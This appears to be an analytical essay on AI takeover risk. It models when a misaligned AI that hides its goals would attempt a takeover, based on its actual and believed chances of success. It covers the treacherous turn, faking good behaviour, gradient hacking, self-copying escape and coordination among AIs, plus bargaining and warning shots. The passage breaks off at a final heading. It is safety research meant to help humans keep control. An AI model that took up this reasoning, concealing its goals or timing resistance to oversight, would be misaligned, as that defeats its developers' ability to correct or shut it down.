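# When an AI could take over and when it believes it could

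## The difference between being able to take over and believing it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AIs permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Most discussion of takeover concerns misaligned AI, which has goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. Developers who discovered such goals would presumably retrain the AI or switch it off. A misaligned AI that understood its situation would therefore have a reason to hide its goals while humans could still do either.

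The standard account of how this might happen is a story in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a much more general system and tests it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. The system behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers let it out, with disastrous results.

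Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and once it "gets sufficiently strong" it strikes "without warning or provocation". The sandbox results in the story were accurate, but they came from an AI that had nothing to gain yet from behaving badly. Bostrom adds that the AI that cooperates need not be the one that strikes. An AI that expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals might accept termination, or even malfunction in some reassuring way, so that engineers trust the next system more.

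*Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, traces the change in behaviour to two abilities. The first is taking what the AI wants by force. An AI that can't do this does better by trading and cooperating. The second is resisting attempts to shut it down or change its goals, and an AI that can't resist has a reason to look friendly. An AI could gain one ability without the other. For example, if it had copied itself beyond its developers' reach, it could resist correction long before it could defeat anyone.

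The same entry records an objection that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made in 2016. He argued that maintaining a web of lies gets complicated quickly, so a system with limited resources would find it easier to learn human values than to fake them. People sometimes call his alternative the "sordid stumble". Goertzel doubted whether an AI could keep up the deception, but an AI that could do so indefinitely would still have to work out when to end it.

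### What "strong enough" leaves out

Bostrom's "sufficiently strong" conflates two conditions. Whether a takeover attempt would work depends on facts about the world, such as how well companies guard their data centres, how fast governments react, and how good the AI is at the things a takeover requires. The AI would decide whether to try based on what it believes about those facts.

In Bostrom's account, an AI believes it can take over exactly when it can. In one of his examples, an AI built to make its sponsor happy works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do this better than good service. Bostrom writes that if the AI is still too weak to get away with this, it might conceal the idea until nobody can resist. The example assumes that the AI can tell when that is. A one-sentence version of *Treacherous Turn*, by plex and others, places the turn at the moment when the AI has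 enough power to pursue its real objective "without risk". But an AI can only act on the risk it perceives, so if it misjudges the risk, it will turn at a different moment.

A more recent argument also shifts between ability and belief. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, divides AI development into a Before and an After. In the book, After begins when an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. In their online supplement, the earlier AI "does not correctly perceive itself" as having a realistic option of killing everyone, and the later one sees that it has. Both passages came up in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a critical response by Boaz Barak, an AI safety researcher at OpenAI.

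The two lines coincide only if AIs judge their chances accurately. An AI that could win but has not noticed is in After by the book's test and in Before by the supplement's. An AI that wrongly thinks it could win is in Before by both tests, yet it has the same incentive to strike as an AI in After.

### Two probabilities and two thresholds

The success chance, p, is the actual probability that a takeover attempt made now would succeed. The AI's estimate, q, is the probability of success the AI assigns and bases its choice on.

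By definition, q is the number that best describes how the system weighs a takeover attempt when it chooses what to do, which doesn't require the system to be conscious. It may differ from what the system reports when asked, since a misaligned AI would have an obvious reason to report a low figure. It is also an estimate made before the attempt. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a study of how well large language models predict their own success on coding tasks, collects each prediction before the model attempts the task, because an AI deciding whether to commit itself would also have to judge its chances beforehand.

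Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that being able to take over is a matter of degree, at least from the AI's point of view. Any given attempt has some probability p of success. Each new system may be more likely to succeed than the last, without there being a particular day on which an AI gains the power to take over.

So anyone who says that an AI "could prevail" has picked a level of p, usually without mentioning it. A definition that allows no risk of failure puts the level close to 100%. One participant in the discussion under Barak's post speaks of an AI that could take over with a likelihood of 95% or more. This report uses 50%, where success is as likely as failure, though nothing special happens at that number. The objective threshold is the first moment at which p reaches this level, and the subjective threshold is the first moment at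 which q does, so that the AI believes it could prevail.

### One percentage point a day

Another participant in that discussion proposed a simple model for comparing the dates. Suppose an AI's chance of success starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a day as it gets smarter or gains resources. An attempt would have a 10% chance of success on day 10 and a 30% chance on day 30, and the objective threshold would fall on day 50.

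Three AIs could have the same actual chance of taking over but estimate it differently. The first might overestimate it by 20 percentage points, the second estimate it accurately, and the third underestimate it by 20.

| AI | Day it believes it could prevail | Actual chance on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates by 20 points | 30 | 30% |
| Accurate | 50 | 50% |
| Underestimates by 20 points | 70 | 70% |

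An AI that overestimates its chances by e points reaches its subjective threshold on day 50 − e, as long as e is at most 50. If the AI underestimates its chances, e is negative. The objective threshold stays on day 50 because p doesn't depend on the AI's estimate of its chances.

The time between the two thresholds depends on both the size of the error and how fast p is rising. If p rises by one point a day, an error of 20 points puts the thresholds 20 days apart. With the same error, they would be 200 days apart if p rose by a tenth of a point a day, and four days apart if it rose by five points a day.

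Progress might also come in jumps, since developers release new models one at a time. Suppose a new model raises the actual chance from 25% to 75% overnight, with the same three errors as before. The overestimating AI's figure goes from 45% to 95%, and the underestimating AI's from 5% to 55%. All three AIs cross both thresholds on the same day, so an error of 20 points doesn't change the date. One commenter on Barak's post thinks the range of capability in which an attempt has a middling chance is probably narrow, and that a new model might skip it.

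Treating the AI's error as constant is also a simplification. An AI could read a persuasive argument that takeover is easy, which would sharply raise its estimate, q, but barely change its actual chance, p. Humans could also improve their security without the AI noticing, which would lower p and leave q unchanged.

A company could even create an error on purpose. The participant who proposed the model imagined a cautious company that tricks its AI into overestimating its chance of winning by five points. An AI that would otherwise have struck on day 23 then strikes on day 18, when its chance is 18%, and the company hopes the attempt fails. In this model, an AI strikes when q passes its bar, the value above which it prefers trying to its best alternative. The example shows that this bar need not be 50%, and it can be well below or well above the level that counts as "could prevail".

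### What an observer would see

At any moment, an AI either could take over or could not, and it either believes that it could or does not. The running example includes all four combinations.

| State of the AI | When it occurs in the example | What an outside observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Could not prevail and does not believe it could | Overestimating AI until day 30, the other two until day 50 | Cooperation |
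| Could not prevail but believes it could | Overestimating AI, days 30 to 49 | A premature attempt that probably fails, or cooperation if the AI holds out for better odds |
| Could prevail but does not believe it could | Underestimating AI, days 50 to 69 | Cooperation |
| Could prevail and believes it could | Overestimating and accurate AIs from day 50, underestimating AI from day 70 | An attempt that probably succeeds, or cooperation if the AI holds out for better odds |

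Cooperation appears in every row, and an AI with no bad intentions would also cooperate, so a long period without a takeover attempt is very weak evidence of which row the world is in. The first and third rows are the most awkward pair because they look identical from outside. In the first, an attempt would probably fail, while in the third (unrecognised capability), only the AI's low opinion of its chances may be holding it back. Carlsmith warns that people will not necessarily know when they first come to depend on an AI's choices in this way. Testing what the AI can do, rather than watching how it behaves, would help to tell the two rows apart.

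Only the case in the second row can produce a warning shot, a failed or limited harmful act that alerts people to a larger danger. *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?* (2023) argues that some AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) will likely make such an attempt, wrongly believing it can take over, before any AGI really can. An attempt that "probably fails" is still dangerous, because on day 30 it succeeds three times in ten, and the outcomes the essay lists for a mistaken attempt range from a useful alarm to a lifeless Earth.

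A failed takeover attempt doesn't prove that the AI misjudged its odds. A reply to *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?* distinguishes an AI that gets its odds wrong from one that knows its odds are poor and tries anyway. An AI that expects a stronger rival to arrive soon might accept a 10% chance as the best it will ever have. An observer would see a failed takeover in both cases, but the implications for the next AI differ, because correcting an AI's estimate of its odds would prevent only the first kind of attempt.

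### When it becomes too late

Distinguishing the thresholds matters in practice because people want to know how long they have. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that people should plan around the point of no return, when those trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to do much about it. That might come years before the events people usually treat as milestones. For the present question, the point of no return can be defined slightly more narrowly as the moment after which humans can no longer prevent or undo a loss of control.

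Such a moment can pass without anyone noticing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay about problems that allow only one attempt, gives the example of the Mars Observer spacecraft. Vapour built up on board over eleven months, but no sensor detected it, and by the time anyone could see the problem, it was too late to correct it.

The point of no return could be the objective threshold or the point when the AI believes it could take over. Suppose developers discover the underestimating AI's goals on day 60, when its actual chance is 60% and its own estimate is 40%, and move to switch it off. If the AI judges resistance hopeless and lets them, then nothing irreversible happened on day 50, and humans had up to 20 days more than the objective threshold suggests. If the prospect of being switched off makes it fight anyway, it will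 probably win, and the extra days were much less useful than they seemed. The overestimating AI is a problem for both answers. If it strikes on day 30 and gets lucky, humanity loses control 20 days before the objective threshold.

How much this difference matters depends on how far, and in which direction, AIs are likely to misjudge their chances. If their estimates are nearly accurate, the two thresholds almost coincide and it matters little which one counts. There is some evidence that their estimates are inaccurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked AI agents to predict whether they would succeed at tasks, and found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. If the AI in the running example overestimated its chances by the same 55 percentage points, it would believe on day 0 that it could prevail,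 when it has no chance. But taking over the world is a very different kind of task, and an AI that overestimates itself on ordinary work might still underestimate its chances of taking over.

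## How an AI's estimate becomes a decision to try or to wait

Whether an AI attempts a takeover depends on q, its estimate of the chance of success, and on how it values winning, losing and whatever it could do instead. An AI that thinks a takeover has a 55% chance of working may still prefer to go on cooperating, just as someone with the same chance of winning a lawsuit may prefer to settle.

### Calculating the bar

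Let S be the value the AI places on a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, and W the value of its best alternative. That alternative might be carrying on as an obedient assistant, accepting a deal, or waiting to try later. An attempt brings S with probability q and F with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is qS + (1 − q)F. This beats the alternative when

q > (W − F) / (S − F).

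The fraction on the right is the threshold for trying. The formula assumes that the AI prefers success to failure and always picks the option with the higher expected value.

If S is 100, F is 0 and W is 60, the bar is 60%. In the running example, where the actual chance rises by one percentage point a day, the AI that overestimates its chance by 20 points tries on day 40, when its actual chance is 40%. The accurate AI tries on day 60 with a 60% chance, and the AI that underestimates by 20 points tries on day 80 with an 80% chance.

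So even the accurate AI tries ten days after it could prevail. On day 50 it knows that its odds are even, but an attempt is worth only 50 and cooperation is worth 60. Its cooperation on day 55 therefore doesn't show that it doubts its own strength.

The bar depends heavily on the other two values. If the AI dreads failure, so that F is −100, the bar rises from 60% to 80%. If failure would only mean some retraining, and F is 40, the bar falls to 33%. If the AI expects its developers to delete it tomorrow, and expects the same if it fights and loses, then W and F are equal, the bar is zero, and the AI would try with any chance of success.

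*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) treats this comparison as central to when AIs would turn aggressive. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued that AIs with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Shulman replied that this tendency is less alarming in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. An attempt with a low chance of success is likely to fail, and the AI also has less reason to make it. An AI that has a 30% chance and would try regardless poses a 30% risk to humanity, but the same AI wouldn't try if it judged its chance accurately and required at least 60%.

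The value of cooperating depends partly on how humans treat the AI. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that humans might switch off at each step. The AI gains one unit of value for every step it keeps running, and it values each later step 1% less than the one before. With a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperating forever is worth about 50 units. A takeover, which always succeeds in this model, is worth 99 units minus whatever the AI loses by taking over, so the AI takes over if it would lose less than about 49 units.

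Saklakov's figures also give the lowest chance of success at which an AI would attempt a takeover that could fail. If the attempt carries no penalty except shutdown on failure, that threshold is 50/99, or about 51%. If the risk of being shut down while cooperating rises to 10% per step, cooperating is worth only about 9 units and the threshold drops to 9%. Humans who become quicker to shut down suspicious AIs therefore also make those AIs more willing to attempt a takeover at low odds.

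### Waiting for better odds

In Saklakov's model the AI takes over at once or never does, because waiting can't improve its chance. He notes that the analysis would be more complicated if the AI grew more capable over time. Most takeover stories assume it does. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an AI that tampers with the rewards its developers use to train it. The developers could shut it down if they found out, so the AI would have to wait to act until it had a workable takeover plan.

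But waiting has its own risks, since the developers might retrain or replace the AI in the meantime. A simple model can show how an AI might weigh better odds against the danger of losing its chance. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it makes several assumptions:

- The actual chance p rises by one point a day, and the AI knows this.
- The AI can make only one attempt.
- Each day it runs the same small risk, h, of losing the opportunity for good.
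- Failure and a lost opportunity are both worth nothing to it, and success is worth the same whenever it comes.

The probability that the opportunity survives until day t is exp(−ht), the usual formula for exponential decay. An AI that plans to try on day t therefore takes over with probability p(t) × exp(−ht). To find the best day, set the rate of change of this product to zero, which gives

p′/p = h,

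where p′ is the daily rise in p. The left side is the percentage by which the AI's chance improves each day. Going from 10% to 11% improves the chance by a tenth, while going from 50% to 51% improves it by only a fiftieth. The AI waits as long as this improvement is larger than the daily risk of losing everything, and tries when the two are equal.

In the example, p′/p is 1/t, so the AI tries on day 1/h. That is day 50 if h is 2% a day and day 20 if h is 5% a day. On day 20, the AI's chance is 20%.

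Trying on day 20 gives this AI an overall chance of success of about 7%. Waiting until day 50 would raise an attempt's chance of success to 50%, but with a 5% daily risk of losing the opportunity, the AI would still have it on day 50 only 8% of the time, for an overall chance of about 4%. So an AI with an accurate estimate can knowingly make an attempt that has an 80% chance of failing. If the daily risk h is below 1%, the AI waits until day 100, when success is certain and it gains nothing by waiting longer.

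This model still has a bar, but it changes over time. On day 30, with h at 2%, the AI would have a 30% chance of success if it tried immediately. If it planned to try on day 50 instead, the opportunity would have a 67% chance of surviving until then, and the attempt would then succeed half the time, so waiting gives it about a 34% chance. The bar on day 30 is therefore 34%, and the AI waits. By day 50, no later date gives it a better chance than trying immediately.

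An AI might also value what happens if it loses its chance to take over, for example if its developers keep it on as a harmless assistant. If that is worth 20 to it on a scale where takeover is worth 100, the AI facing a 2% daily risk tries on day 70 instead of day 50, because losing its chance would be less bad for it.

### Which mistakes change the date

Raising or lowering the AI's estimate by a fixed number of points moves the attempt by the same number of days, just as it did with a bar of 60%.

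| AI | Day of attempt if h is 2% | Day of attempt if h is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates by 20 points | 30 | 0 |
| Accurate | 50 | 20 |
| Underestimates by 20 points | 70 | 40 |

The actual chance of success is 0% on day 0 and rises by one percentage point a day. An AI that overestimates its chance by 20 points and faces a 5% daily risk tries on day 0, when it has no chance. It believes that its chance is 20% and that it cannot do better by waiting.

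A proportional error, by contrast, need not change when the AI tries. An AI that inflates every estimate by half believes its chance is 75% when it is really 50%, and believes the chance improves by 1.5 points a day when it really improves by 1. The daily improvement is still 2% of its estimate (1.5/75), so with h at 2% it tries on day 50, as the accurate AI does.

This result assumes that the AI gets nothing if it loses its chance. With a fixed alternative worth 60, the inflating AI would try on day 40 instead of day 60. With the consolation prize of 20, it would try on about day 63 instead of day 70. Still, the result is a reason to interpret measurements of overconfidence carefully. The coding agents that predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22% may have added 55 points to their chances or multiplied them by three and a half. We can't tell which from an average, and the two could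 imply quite different dates.

An AI can also be wrong about the danger it faces. If h is really 2% but the AI believes it is 5%, it tries on day 20 instead of day 50, even though it knows its odds of success exactly. If it believes h is 1%, it plans to wait until day 100 and will probably lose the opportunity long before then.

Optimism about the future makes an AI wait too long, while optimism about the present makes it try too early. Suppose an AI judges its current chance correctly but expects that chance to rise by two percentage points a day from now on. With h at 5%, it waits until day 40, twice as long as it should by its own standards. An AI might well overestimate both its current strength and its rate of improvement, in which case the two mistakes would partly cancel out.

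*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that a trained system with goals of its own has a reason to deceive its developers by feigning good behaviour only if it expects the threat of modification to end someday. The expectation need not be true. A system that wrongly believes it will get an opportunity to defect might behave well in preparation for it, possibly for as long as the system exists.

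### Why an AI might be in a hurry

One argument for acting early is that an AI hiding its goals may still be in training, and training could change those goals. Humans have little reason to care whether one unintelligible goal replaces another, but for an AI that holds the first goal, the replacement would be a disaster.

Training could change an AI's goal even if the AI performs well only in order to look good. Such an AI will perform equally well whatever it ultimately wants, so training exerts no pressure either to alter the goal or to preserve it, and the goal could change as a side effect of other adjustments. The AI might try to protect its goal by steering its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. This seems to be very difficult. The argument for haste requires only that AIs become able to attempt a takeover before they become able to protect their goals.

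In the model of waiting, gradual changes in the AI's goals add to h. If the AI faces a 1% daily risk of deletion and thinks changes in its goals reduce the value of success by another 1% each day, it acts as though h were 2% and tries to take over on day 50.

The strength of this pressure depends on what the AI thinks of its future self. It might accept a successor goal close enough to its present one in exchange for better odds of taking over. This gets complicated if each small change looks acceptable but together they add up to a large one. Some people also doubt that AIs will have fixed goals they would want to protect from training. If they don't, this reason for haste disappears.

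An AI that waits may also be replaced. Developers drop models for many reasons, some unrelated to how the model behaved. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* argues that an AI at around human level might try to destroy humanity despite poor odds, since its developers may discard it once they finish testing it. The AI would also gain nothing by leaving the attempt to stronger successors, which the essay predicts will have different goals because even modest changes to a model's structure or starting conditions should produce different values.

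The decision model assumes that waiting makes the AI stronger. That isn't true if the improvement comes only from new AIs with different goals. The older AI's own chance of taking over then doesn't rise while it waits, so any risk of losing the opportunity is a reason to try now, if it is ever going to try.

It is unclear whether an AI's successors would share its goals. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, prompted some discussion of this question. Similar training might produce similar goals, but that wouldn't help an AI that cares about what happens to itself in particular. It also isn't obvious that an AI could deliberately pass its goals on to its successor, since its own developers tried and failed to give it the goals they wanted.

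An AI could also have reason to wait even if its own chance of taking over never improves. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a model at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising within a few years. If it can survive until then, it can join in. However, it might not get much power afterwards, which gives it less reason to take the risk.

### Bad estimates and knowing gambles

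An AI that misjudges its odds and an AI that accepts poor odds could attempt a takeover on the same day. Suppose both try on day 20, when each has a 20% chance of success. The first requires a 60% chance before it will try, but it overestimates its chance by 40 percentage points, so its attempt is miscalibrated. The second estimates its chance correctly but faces a 5% risk each day of losing the opportunity, so it knowingly gambles rather than wait.

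To tell the two apart after a failure, investigators would need to know what chance of success each AI thought it had beforehand and what it expected to happen if it did nothing. A single attempt may also be a mix of both. An AI could overestimate its chance by 20 percentage points, exaggerate the threat of replacement, and be willing to try at fairly low odds.

Correcting an AI's estimate or reassuring it about replacement can delay its takeover attempt until the attempt is more likely to succeed. With a corrected estimate, the first AI tries on day 60, when it has a 60% chance, instead of on day 20. Reassuring the second AI about replacement cuts its daily risk from 5% to 2% and postpones its attempt from day 20 to day 50. In the model, this raises its overall chance of taking over from 7% to 18%, because the attempt is 50% likely to succeed instead of 20%, while the chance that the opportunity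 lasts until the attempt is 37% in both cases. Humans gain 40 days in the first case and 30 in the second, but the extra time helps only if they use it, for instance to discover the AI's goals or to make cooperation more attractive than takeover.

This model assumes that the AI plans carefully, but the first AIs with some chance of taking over might not. Some may strike early, and others may wait for no good reason. Arguably, any AI with even a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would have to be quite rational in general. That seems right about its understanding of the world, but it is less clear that it would be good at weighing its present goals against those of its future self, since training may never have rewarded that skill. The model is probably more reliable about whether each pressure favors trying or waiting than about when a particular AI would act.

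### Bargaining, and how it breaks down

An AI has more options than attempting a takeover or waiting to attempt one, the only two in the argument for haste. Few people consider conquering the world to get what they want. An AI weaker than everyone else combined could trade, negotiate, seek legal rights or argue publicly for what it values, and its arguments might keep influencing people even after its developers had deleted it. If its odds of taking over were poor, these alternatives could easily be worth more to it than an attempt.

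In the formula, they raise W. But an AI can't negotiate over its goals without admitting that they differ from its developers' goals. If it expects the developers to respond by retraining it, negotiation is worth very little to it, and staying silent may be better.

Humans could try to dissuade an AI from attempting a takeover by offering it payment. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, a 2026 paper by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, points out that if an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over, it will refuse anything less than half the resources in the universe. The AI also may not believe an offer that large.

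Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that each additional unit matters less to them than the last. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100. If a modest payment is worth 90 to it on a scale where taking over is worth 100, its bar for trying is a 90% chance of success. In the running example, the accurate AI would then wait until day 90. The AI that underestimates itself by 20 points would never try, because its estimate never rises above 80%.

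The offer's effect depends on whether the AI trusts it. If the AI thinks there is only a two-thirds chance that humans will pay, and expects nothing otherwise, the payment is worth 60 and the bar for trying is back at 60%. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests getting around this by favouring deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, without long-term promises.

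Shulman had made a similar proposal in 2010, which was to build AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy and to make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what they get by cooperating and what they would get by successful aggression. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies the idea to AIs that can't yet plausibly disempower anyone. Its main example is an AI that mostly wants to help but cares so much about scoring well that its safety research is sloppy. Giving it the score it wants might let it do the research properly.

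Payment won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain of winning. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris expect that AIs powerful enough to take over would reject such deals, while weaker ones may have no other good options. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that paying the weaker AIs would therefore remove the warning shots and leave only the attempts that succeed. The reply was that an AI which accepts payment to reveal its misalignment also provides a warning, without the damage. That works if humans find the evidence convincing, but a paid confession is easier to dismiss than an attack.

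Two sides may fail to reach a deal even when both would gain from one. Political scientists have long studied this problem in wars between states. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies their work to conflict between humans and AIs. In the model he uses, two sides dispute a pot of resources. The winner of a war gets the whole pot, but fighting destroys part of it, so there should always be some division that both sides prefer to war.

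For example, suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the pot, to each of them. Any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% leaves both better off.

Now suppose the AI believes its chance is 80% while humans still put it at 50%. The AI demands at least 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and humans will concede at most 60%, so no deal is possible. With these figures, bargaining fails once the AI's estimate of its own chance exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 25 points. If war would destroy only 10% of the pot, a gap of just over 11 points is enough.

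In this model, an AI's overconfidence is neither sufficient nor necessary for war. If humans share its inflated view, and both sides put the AI's chance of winning at 70%, many deals would be acceptable to both. War can also start because humans are overconfident. Goldstein expects many humans to think of AIs as docile tools and to treat their own victory as certain. In the first example, such people would concede at most 20% of the pot, so an AI that correctly put its chance of winning at 50% would do better by fighting.

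Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a conflict. Scores on multiple-choice tests are weak evidence of who would win, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. The two sides may also reason very differently about the same evidence. Both would have an incentive to bluff, and bluffs work better when neither side knows how strong the other is. Partly for this reason, Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, though the measurements would have to persuade the AI as well as the humans.

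Agreement about the odds might not be enough to prevent a conflict, because the odds are changing. Humans who expect AIs to become much stronger have little reason to trust a deal that the AIs could later renegotiate by force, and may prefer to strike first, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An AI that anticipates this has learned, in terms of the model of waiting, that h is higher than it thought, and it may strike before the humans do.

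Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power. Goldstein's example is an off-switch. An AI that accepts one becomes easier to defeat in any later dispute, so a promise of good treatment is worth less to the AI after it agrees than before.

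## The view that the ability to succeed marks the point of no return

Some people think the danger begins once an AI could actually take over, and that whether it believes it could is a minor detail. The natural starting point for their case is Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, which examines the common claim that humanity has to get AI safety right on its "first critical try".

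Carlsmith calls an action a critical try if it relies on some assumption and would end in disaster if that assumption were false. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could be poisoned, but nobody worries about this because it almost certainly isn't. A first critical try is frightening when failure is reasonably likely and people can't learn enough from safer cases beforehand. Engineers were able to learn enough from safer cases before the moon landing, and the landing succeeded.

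People usually picture an AI's takeover attempt beginning when the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom defines this as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In Carlsmith's version, the AI would succeed if it tried to kill or disempower all humans. Taken literally, that means a chance of success p close to 100%, which the AI in the running example doesn't reach until weeks after day 50.

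### From weakness to choice

Carlsmith singles out the first moment when an AI could succeed in taking over, because from then on humanity's survival depends on the AI's motives and choices. Until then, an AI that tried to take over would fail, so humanity would survive whatever the AI wanted.

The AI is roughly comparable to a bank cashier. While she can't open the vault, she is no threat to it, whatever her intentions. Once the combination is on a slip of paper in her drawer, the vault is safe only as long as she is honest or doesn't realise what the slip is.

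Carlsmith doesn't say that anything irreversible happens when an AI becomes able to take over. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage might not want to use it, in which case the path was safe all along, even if nobody could have known that. He also points out that people can still learn from failures that don't kill everyone, such as catching an AI in an attempted takeover. The claim that humans have effectively lost control by then needs a further argument, which must address whether the AI knows it could succeed as well as whether it wants to.

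### The argument from dependence

For a misaligned AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. From the objective threshold onwards, a takeover attempt would probably succeed.
2. If the AI doesn't make one, only its motives or its ignorance can be holding it back.
3. Humans did not choose that ignorance and can't rely on it.
4. So they should plan as if they had already lost control.

The second step allows for a misaligned AI that knows it could win but hasn't met its threshold for trying. That threshold is higher if the AI dislikes what a takeover would involve, such as lying or killing. Carlsmith calls this dislike "inhibition" in a 2025 follow-up essay.

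The AI's motives offer less protection as it gets stronger. An AI that is nearly certain to win can ignore the consequences of failure. If it also has many routes to victory, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. It then has reason to take over if it prefers ruling the world, even slightly, to its best alternative. Carlsmith uses this to explain why the older literature on AI risk, which mostly imagined an AI with overwhelming power, could conclude that the AI would try to take over while saying so little about its incentives.

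The third step matters most here. Carlsmith considers an AI that would favour a plan for taking over if it thought of one, but never does. He compares it to a sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour. He worries about depending on this, because safety then requires a superintelligent AI to keep making a mistake. The same worry applies to an AI that thinks about takeover but underestimates its chance of success.

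It matters how long such a mistake lasts. If the AI that underestimates its chance by 20 points has a 2% chance each day of discovering its error, perhaps by reading something or by reasoning more carefully, it has about a 33% chance of discovering it in the 20 days between the two thresholds. If p rose so slowly that the thresholds were 200 days apart, the chance would be about 98%. Slow progress therefore gives the AI more time to notice its error, even though it seems to give humans more time between the thresholds.

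Developers may not know that they are relying on an AI's mistake about what it can do. Carlsmith expects arguments that near-term AIs are safe to rest largely on claims about what those AIs can't do. A developer who makes such a claim on day 55 of the example is wrong, but nothing happens, because the AI makes the same mistake. The developer then attributes the good result to the AI's weakness, as a bank manager who doesn't know about the slip of paper might.

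*Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives a reason to think that earlier experience won't help much. Researchers have to develop their safety methods on AIs whose failures humanity would survive. Those AIs couldn't take over and, if they reason correctly, don't believe they could. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. Even if the person doesn't change, they can tell which sum is worth stealing.

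This problem is worse when an AI could take over but doesn't realise it. Its behaviour from day 50 to day 69 looks like evidence of how an AI acts when it has the power to take over, but the AI doesn't yet believe it has that power. If developers give it more access because it behaved well during that period, they raise p further.

### Whose belief matters when there are several AIs

The argument so far assumes one AI with one estimate. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, and only the first fits that assumption.

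| Type of advantage | What would disempower humanity | Beliefs that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over, without help from other AIs | That AI's estimate of its own chance |
| Coordination | A group of AIs works together, and is able to do so | Each member's estimate of the group's chance, and of whether the others would join |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Each AI's estimate of whether its own, possibly much smaller, bid would work |
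| Long-term correlation | The same, spread over a long period | The same, but humans have more time to notice and respond |

When success depends on coordination, a group of AIs may be able to take over even though none of its members believes that an attempt would work. Suppose ten AIs would have a 90% chance of taking over if all of them joined, and no chance otherwise. Each knows this but thinks that each of the other nine is only 90% likely to join. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that all nine join is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Each AI therefore puts the chance of a successful takeover at 0.9 × 0.39, or about 35%, which is below the subjective threshold even though the group is far past the objective one.

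This kind of ignorance could disappear quickly. If the AIs exchange a few messages and each becomes 99% sure of every other member, their estimates jump to about 82%, although the group is no stronger. They might not need the messages if they were copies of one model. A copy could reason that the others will probably all do the same thing, so a 90% chance that one joins is close to a 90% chance that they all do, which would put its estimate at about 81%. However, copies needn't share a goal, since each might want power for itself.

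Carlsmith's definition requires that the group be able to coordinate. If the AIs have no unmonitored way to communicate and can't otherwise predict one another, they arguably lack the advantage. Humans could therefore try to remove the ability itself, which is safer than hoping the AIs don't notice it.

When AIs' actions are correlated, humans could lose control without any AI thinking about taking over the world. One AI might escape from its developer and copy itself onto servers in one country, and another might later do the same elsewhere without having heard of the first. Each needs only to believe that its own escape will work, and might correctly put its chance of ruling the world at zero. Humans could still lose everything if enough AIs did this faster than anyone could contain them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people can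 lose control through disruption by AIs, even if no AI gains it.

In these cases, no single estimate, q, marks the subjective threshold when it rises past 50%. It matters more whether something makes many AIs act at once. If their attempts came six months apart, humans might recover from the first before the second began. A war or a natural disaster could trigger simultaneous attempts by improving the odds for all of the AIs. One AI's visible rebellion could also prompt others to act, because they might hope to join a winning side or fear that a crackdown will ruin their own chances.

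The objective threshold may also come much earlier if groups of AIs are counted. An AI that can take over alone is a group of one, so the first group able to take over can't appear later than the first such AI. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI could ever take over, and that this may be achievable. But guarding against a superintelligent hacker may require another superintelligent AI to run the defences, and the two might be able to take over together even if the hacker couldn't alone.

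This is partly why people who agree that there will be a first critical try disagree about when it will happen. A commenter on *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* listed three candidates: the whole project of handing safety work over to AIs, the first moment when AIs could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence that those AIs would eventually build. The second depends on what the AIs could actually do as a group, and they might not recognise that they had reached that point.

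### Whether dependence is irreversible

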